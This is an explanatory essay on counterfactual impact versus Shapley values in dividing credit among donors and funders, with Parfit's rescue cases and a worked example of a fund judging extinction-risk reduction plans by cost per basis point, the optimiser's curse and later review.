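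Each donor is reporting counterfactual impact, the difference between the results with and without a given contributor. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that both claims are correct and that the mistake is adding them. The donors' joint impact is the difference between the result when both give and the result when neither does, which is $200.

Counterfactual impact also depends on how other people would have acted otherwise. Suppose a malaria charity spends $1 million on bed nets, and a government that would otherwise have spent $500,000 on nets spends that money on something half as useful. The charity's impact is then equivalent to $750,000 of nets: its own $1 million, minus the $500,000 the government would have spent on nets, plus $250,000 for what the government did instead.

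The Shapley value, from game theory, divides credit for the $200 so that the donors' shares add up to the total. Each donor's share is the average of what they add across every possible order of joining. The first donor to join adds nothing, because one promise alone produces no donation, and the second adds $200. Each donor is first in one order and second in the other, so each gets credit for $100.

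For n contributors, contributor i's credit is:

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that excludes contributor i. Each group has s members and would achieve v(S) on its own. The fraction is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

### Parfit's rescue missions

It is dangerous to divide a result into shares and use them to decide what to do. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) called this the first of five mistakes in moral mathematics and gave two examples.

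A hundred miners are trapped, and four people are willing to stand on a platform, which is enough to raise the lift that saves the miners. You could join the four as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten people. If all five of you share the credit for the hundred miners equally, your share is 20 lives, which is more than ten, so you join. But the four would have saved the miners without you, so your joining saves no additional miners and the ten people die.

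In the other case, only you and three other people can help, and all four of you are needed to save the hundred. You could save 50 people elsewhere instead. If you count only your share of the hundred, which is 25 lives, you leave, and 50 more people die than if you had stayed.

Parfit considers adjusting your share to include your effect on the other rescuers' shares. In the case with five rescuers, your share is 20 lives, but your arrival reduces each of the other four shares from 25 to 20, so your contribution is 20 − (4 × 5), or zero. Where all four rescuers are needed, you could add the 75 lives that your arrival gives the other three to your own 25, for a total of 100. Both answers are right, but they are now the difference you make, not your share of the total.

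*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) restates the argument against a critic who thought that when a bed net saves a boy, the donor to the bed net charity should share the credit with the nets' inventors and the boy's mother. It adds that equal shares would, oddly, give you credit for half a life if you paid a person $100 to deliver a medicine that saves a life, but for the whole life if you paid a robot $100 to deliver it.

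### The case for Shapley values

Judging every contributor by counterfactual impact can also lead a group to choose a worse outcome. Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. One project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Two others cost $1,000 each and do ten units each. If Alice and Bob fund the large project together, each has a counterfactual impact of 15. If they fund one small project each, each has an impact of only ten, but the total is 20 units instead of 15. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the large project and ten each for the small ones, so choosing by Shapley value leads to the better outcome.

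Sempere also gives cases in which counterfactual impact vanishes. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so neither had any counterfactual impact, while the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. If ten people publish the same dangerous AI model, and the first release causes all the damage, each can say that the damage would have happened anyway. Shapley values assign each person a tenth of the responsibility.

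The Shapley value is the only rule with all of these properties:

- The credits add up to the total.
- Contributors who are interchangeable get equal credit.
- Anyone who never adds anything gets none.
- The credit for two separate results is the sum of the credits for each.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls it the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. That is too strong, because these properties make it a good way to divide credit but not to choose between actions.

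Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 towards the large project and can't get it back. Alice can either complete it and add 15 units, or fund a small project and add 10. If she still expects only 7.5 units of credit for the large project, she will choose the small one, which adds five fewer units. A defender of Shapley values answered in a forum discussion that Bob's payment is now a fact and not a decision, so Alice should get credit for all 15. This correction is sensible, but it makes Alice's Shapley value the same as her counterfactual impact, because she is the only one left to decide.

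Parfit's case with four necessary rescuers needs a correction too. If the calculation includes the 50 people you could save elsewhere, you add 50 lives in each of the three positions in the joining order where the rescue team is still incomplete, and 100 when you join last. Your credit is the average, 62.5 lives, which is more than 50, so you have no reason to leave. But this calculation assumes that the group will carry out its best available plan, and somebody has to find that plan before dividing the credit.

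Defenders of counterfactual impact say that Alice and Bob haven't considered all their options. If Alice can persuade Bob to switch, persuading him adds five units, so she should do it to maximise her counterfactual impact. This works if they can talk. If they can't, and Bob will fund the large project whatever she does, she should join him.

Parfit also saw this problem. He wrote that someone who has done the best thing available, given what everyone else did, may still have acted wrongly. In his view, they should have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have done better, and whether they could have persuaded it to. Alice and Bob fail that test when they fund the large project, because they could improve the result together, though neither could alone.

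### Deciding what to do and dividing the credit

A reader of the 2026 restatement pointed out that counterfactual impact is for deciding what to do next, while the Shapley value is for dividing credit, such as when deciding whom to thank, pay or give a prize.

Shapley values and counterfactual values can differ widely, as the example of the thousand researchers shows. Together, the researchers reduce the risk from 20% to 7.4%, or by about 1,264 basis points. They are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of about 1.26 basis points. But removing any one of them would raise the risk by only 0.74 basis points. A funder deciding whether to hire one more researcher should use a figure just below 0.74, because paying for 1.26 would be overpaying by about 70%.

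Evaluators can also easily discount the same effect twice. Suppose a voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would be worth $10 billion to society. The vote is worth $10,000 in expectation. The forum post on acting in concert argues that sharing credit would make voting pointless, because each of ten million voters would multiply the one-in-a-million chance by an equal share of the benefit. A commenter replied that you can use the share or the chance, but not both.

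Another problem with Shapley values is that they depend on who counts as a contributor. In Sempere's example, an Indian state vaccinates three million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000 for $100,000. If the state counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations at 40 cents each. If the state counts as ten agencies, all necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000 at $2.20 each, even though its work and its effect are the same. An organisation could exploit this by splitting up. If two organisations are both necessary, each gets half the credit, but if one splits into two necessary halves, those halves get two thirds between them.

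A funder who sets a bar in dollars per basis point has to specify which measure applicants should use. If four organisations are all needed to remove a basis point, each one's cost per basis point is four times as high with Shapley values as with counterfactual impact. If the measure isn't specified, an applicant who uses Shapley values will lose to an equally cost-effective one who uses counterfactual impact.

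### A procedure for several funders

Suppose a group of funders pays for three projects to stop unchecked DNA orders, and all three succeed. Two teams each spend $8 million writing screening software, and a third spends $12 million recruiting companies to use it. Either team's software would remove one basis point of risk if companies used it, and having both would remove no more. Without recruitment, no company would use the software.

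1. **Estimate the whole programme.** The funders compare the risk if they fund everything with the risk if they fund nothing. Here the programme removes one basis point for $28 million, which is below a bar of $40 million.
2. **Estimate the loss from removing each part.** The estimate should allow for what everyone else would do in response. Removing either software team loses nothing, and removing the recruiters loses the whole basis point.
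3. **Drop one part at a time.** Once one software team has gone, removing the other would lose a full basis point. A funder who relied on the original estimates and dropped both would save $16 million and be left with recruiters who had nothing to offer. With one software team and the recruiters, the programme costs $20 million and removes as much risk as before.
4. **Compare it with a different programme.** Removing parts one by one would never show Alice and Bob that two small projects are better than one large one. Elga and his colleagues suggest showing decision makers complete ways of dividing the budget, each with its effect on total risk.
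5. **Divide the credit last, and check the sum.** In the original programme of three teams, the recruiters add the basis point unless they come first, which happens in two of the six possible orders, so they get two thirds of the credit. Each software team gets a sixth, and the total is one basis point. If the funders' published claims add up to more than that, somebody is reporting counterfactual impact as if it were a share.

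The last step becomes impractical for large programmes. Ten parts can be combined in 1,024 ways, and 30 parts in more than a billion. Sempere suggests approximating, which people who use Shapley values in machine learning do by sampling some of the combinations. But each sampled combination still needs its own estimate of existential risk, and estimating even one causal chain involves a lot of guesswork. Funders can keep the work manageable by grouping their grants into a few parts, as long as they agree on the groups before anyone calculates the credit.

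## A worked example: one target and three plans

Suppose a fund with $100 million estimates the risk of human extinction this century at 10% and is considering three plans. The fund and every input in this example are invented, including the plans' costs and effects.

- Plan A costs $20 million and sets up a network that tests sewage for new viruses. Alone, it removes 0.5 basis points of risk.
- Plan B costs $60 million and builds factories that stand ready to make vaccines. Alone, it removes 2 basis points.
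- Plan C costs $20 million and pays for research into a theory that would let humanity eliminate every danger of extinction. It has a one-in-a-million chance of working.

A and B together remove 6.5 basis points, because the factories can start weeks earlier if the network raises the alarm.

The fund writes its target before it reads the applications:

1. The fund wants to prevent human extinction.
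2. It measures progress in basis points of extinction risk.
3. It counts the risk from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100.
4. The baseline is what would happen if the fund spent nothing, which carries a 10% risk.
5. A plan or combination of plans must cost at most $50 million per expected basis point. It must not make surviving futures worse by enough to cancel the benefit.
6. A remaining risk above 1% is unacceptable. The fund will publish the gap, but it won't reject a plan for failing to close it.
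7. An outside reviewer estimates each reduction step by step, then repeats the verdict with the reduction cut to a tenth.
8. The fund chooses plans by the difference they make, and divides the credit afterwards by Shapley value.

### What each plan costs per basis point

Dividing a plan's cost by the bar of $50 million gives the smallest reduction that would justify the plan. For C, the whole risk is 1,000 basis points, and a millionth of that is 0.001 basis points.

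| Plan | Cost | Expected reduction in basis points | Smallest worthwhile reduction | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | 0.5 | 0.4 | $40 million |
| B | $60 million | 2 | 1.2 | $30 million |
| A and B | $80 million | 6.5 | 1.6 | $12.3 million |
| C | $20 million | 0.001 | 0.4 | $20 billion |

Plans A and B each meet the target alone, and together they meet it easily. Plan C misses it by a factor of 400. Plan C also costs almost seven times as much as $3 billion per basis point, the level above which NunoSempere would definitely not fund a plan.

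C's supporters might appeal to Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, but A does better on that figure. C saves a billion lives in expectation, at two cents each, while A saves 500 billion for the same total cost.

The fund can reject C without any rule about tiny probabilities. C would pass at its current cost if its chance of success were 1 in 2,500, or at its current chance if it cost $50,000. A rule against chances below 1 in 100,000 would also exclude C at $20 million, but it would still exclude C if the researchers needed only $1,000. At that price, C would cost $1 million per basis point and be the best bargain available.

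The fund should keep its last $20 million rather than spend it on C, even though it has exactly the $100 million needed for all three plans. If a plan that only just meets the bar appears next year, that money will buy a reduction of 0.4 basis points, 400 times what C offers.

### Who gets the credit

Suppose A and B together reduce the risk by 6.5 basis points, and each team reports the difference its plan made. Without A, the reduction would have been 2 basis points, so A's team claims 4.5. Without B, it would have been 0.5, so B's team claims 6. The two claims add up to 10.5 basis points, which is 4 more than the plans achieved together.

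The Shapley values do add up to 6.5.

| | Credit for A | Credit for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| B joins first | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |

If credit depended on the order of joining, A's team would get nine times as much for going second. Sempere describes a donor who exploits this by waiting until her partner has paid, then claiming credit for the whole result. Averaging each team's credit over both orders removes the reward for waiting.

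If B is already going ahead, adding A reduces risk by 4.5 basis points for $20 million, or about $4.4 million per basis point. Dividing the same $20 million by A's Shapley value of 2.5 basis points gives $8 million per basis point. Both figures are below the bar here, but if the bar were $6 million, a fund using the Shapley figure would wrongly turn A down.

### The risk that remains

A and B lower the risk from 10% to 9.935%. That is nearly ten times the fund's ceiling of 1%.

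Getting from 9.935% to 1% means removing another 893.5 basis points. At $12.3 million each, this would cost about $11 billion, or 110 times the fund's budget. That estimate assumes the price per basis point stays the same, which it almost certainly wouldn't, since A and B deal only with pandemics and the cheapest work tends to get done first. At the bar of $50 million per basis point, the cost would be about $45 billion.

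Publishing the gap at least stops the fund from describing a good purchase as a solution. The gap is also a reason for governments to act, since they have the money and legal powers to address the other 893.5 basis points.

### Whether the surviving future gets worse

A and B could do lasting harm. Governments might get used to monitoring people through the sewage network, or agree to finance the factories only in return for emergency powers that nobody repeals. Suppose the harm lowers by 0.1% the value of any future in which humanity survives.

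We again set the value of a surviving future to 1 and multiply it by the chance of survival.

- Without the plans: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- With the plans: 0.90065 × 0.999 = 0.89975

The better chance of survival adds 0.00065 to the future's expected value, and the damage to surviving futures subtracts about 0.0009. Plans A and B therefore make the future worse in expectation, even though they meet the target. They would break even if the damage were about 0.07%.

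Even that may be too generous, because the futures that the plans save may be worse than average. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible one. A badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If a plan prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the future it saves is worth only 1.9% on average, compared with 10% for the average of the two worlds. With these numbers, the benefit of A and B shrinks to about a fifth of its previous size, and they break even at a loss of around 0.014%. Forethought thinks the general effect is probably real but calls it debatable, since some dangers may be greatest in the worlds with the most to gain.

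A pandemic that drove humans extinct might leave other animals alive, and Forethought considers it more likely than not that one of those species would eventually build a civilisation. If there were an even chance of a successor civilisation as good as ours would have been, preventing our extinction would be half as valuable.

But the harm has to be permanent to do this much damage. If humanity would otherwise have a million years of equal value ahead, a 0.1% loss that ends after one century does only a ten-thousandth as much damage as one that never ends. Since nobody can tell a permanent loss of 0.05% from one of 0.1%, the fund should ask what would make the harm permanent. For example, it could require the network to publish only district totals, and it could refuse to pay for factories that come with emergency powers. With those conditions, the fund has no particular reason to expect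 a permanent loss, and A and B pass.

### If the estimate is ten times too high

If every reduction in risk were a tenth as large, each basis point would cost ten times as much: $400 million for A, $300 million for B, and $123 million for the two together. None of them would pass. Even with both, the risk would fall only to 9.9935%, reaching the ceiling would cost about $110 billion, and a permanent loss of 0.007% would cancel the benefit.

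An error of this size is quite possible. If the superforecasters were right that engineered pathogens pose about one basis point of extinction risk, and natural pandemics add little, then the total risk is well below the 6.5 basis points that A and B are supposed to remove. Even if the plans eliminated all of that risk, they would cost about $80 million per basis point.

The estimates for these plans are also more likely to be too high because the fund picked plans whose estimates looked good. This is called the optimiser's curse. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated an evaluator choosing the best of 30 charities. The charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, and the evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50. The errors were as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it, but the chosen charity's estimate was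 typically about 25% too high, because a charity was more likely to be chosen if its effect was overestimated.

The results got worse when half of the charities were speculative, with errors four times as large. A speculative charity then had the highest estimate 93% of the time, but it usually wasn't the best charity. Always choosing the highest estimate from the well-understood half saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall.

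The correction that titotal tests starts from a guess that a plan does nothing and moves only part of the way towards the estimate. The estimate gets a weight of:

1 ÷ [1 + (spread of the errors ÷ spread of the true effects)²]

This gives a weight of 0.8 to the well-understood charities and 0.2 to the speculative ones. A and B together need a weight of at least 0.25 to meet the bar, so they pass at 0.8 and fail at 0.2. In practice nobody knows either spread for plans like these. The discount can be large even when there is evidence from a trial. GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. With that multiplier, A and B would cost about $95 million per basis point.

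The fund shouldn't automatically reject the pair. It still passes if the estimate is up to four times too high, and it passes at $32 million per basis point if the plans don't help each other at all. If 6.5 is either right or ten times too high, the fund should go ahead as long as it thinks there is at least a 16% chance that 6.5 is right. A fund that accepts the superforecasters' view of pandemics should reject the pair, but one that thinks the danger is 50 or 100 times larger, as some experts do, has a good case for funding it.

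### A review after five years

By 2032, a reviewer can find out whether the network and the factories exist, what they cost and how well they work. The fund should write down what it expects before it pays, such as "the network will detect nine out of ten harmless test samples within a week". *Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (National Academy of Sciences, 2012), which assessed an American programme that helps other countries secure or destroy dangerous weapons and materials, recommends setting a minimum and an aspirational level for each measure. A joint exercise could also show how many weeks the factories gain from the network's warning, which is the reason to think the plans are worth more together.

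The reviewer should be careful with measures chosen only because they are easy to collect. The Defense Department admitted that it could count the equipment it supplied and the training events it held, but needed better evidence that practices had changed. The number of missiles dismantled is what the National Academy of Sciences calls a "direct metric", because it is tied to the objective itself. A sewage network has no measure that direct. Its managers could halve the cost of each test by sampling only in cities that already have good laboratories, but the network would then be less likely to catch an outbreak anywhere else.

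Nobody will be able to establish that the risk fell by 6.5 basis points or any other amount. Humanity's survival to 2032 would be weak evidence that the fund worked, because the chance of surviving without it was about 99.3% if the 10% is spread evenly over the period. We can't observe the same world without the fund, and even the weapons programme had too few projects for meaningful control groups. Some failures also go unseen. The National Academy of Sciences points out that the Defense Department may never know how many people with a dangerous disease didn't go to hospital.

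A real review of a programme almost exactly this size had the same limits. Between 2014 and 2020, the MacArthur Foundation made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to reduce nuclear risk. It wanted a more stable system of nuclear treaties and rules by 2025, and a negotiated agreement on weapons materials by 2030. *Nuclear Challenges* (ORS Impact, 2020) could link the grantees' work to particular decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and American funding for research into submarines that run on less dangerous fuel. It also found that grantees had kept diplomats talking while treaties collapsed.

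But the system was considerably weaker in 2020 than in 2015, and the evaluators saw no clear "line of sight" from the grants to the foundation's longer-term goals. This doesn't show whether the money was wasted, since the system might have been even weaker without it. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* says the evaluation found a "significant impact" towards reducing nuclear risk, which is a stronger claim than a list of policy ideas, meetings and national decisions can support.

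Malaria charities are much easier to evaluate, because children die of malaria every year and evaluators can count the deaths. GiveWell reviewed a 2023 grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and found that the nets had cut the risk of child death by about 25%. If the fund had paid for plan C, a similar review would have been nearly useless, because the research would almost certainly have failed whether its chance of success was 1 in a million or the 1 in 2,500 needed to justify the cost.

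For A and B, the review can still improve the next decision. Suppose the factories work in 2032 but the network doesn't. The fund has spent $80 million for B's 2 basis points, or $40 million per basis point, which still meets the bar. It also has $20 million left. If a working network would add 4.5 basis points, as originally estimated, spending the full $20 million on repairs is worthwhile as long as the repairs have at least a 9% chance of succeeding.
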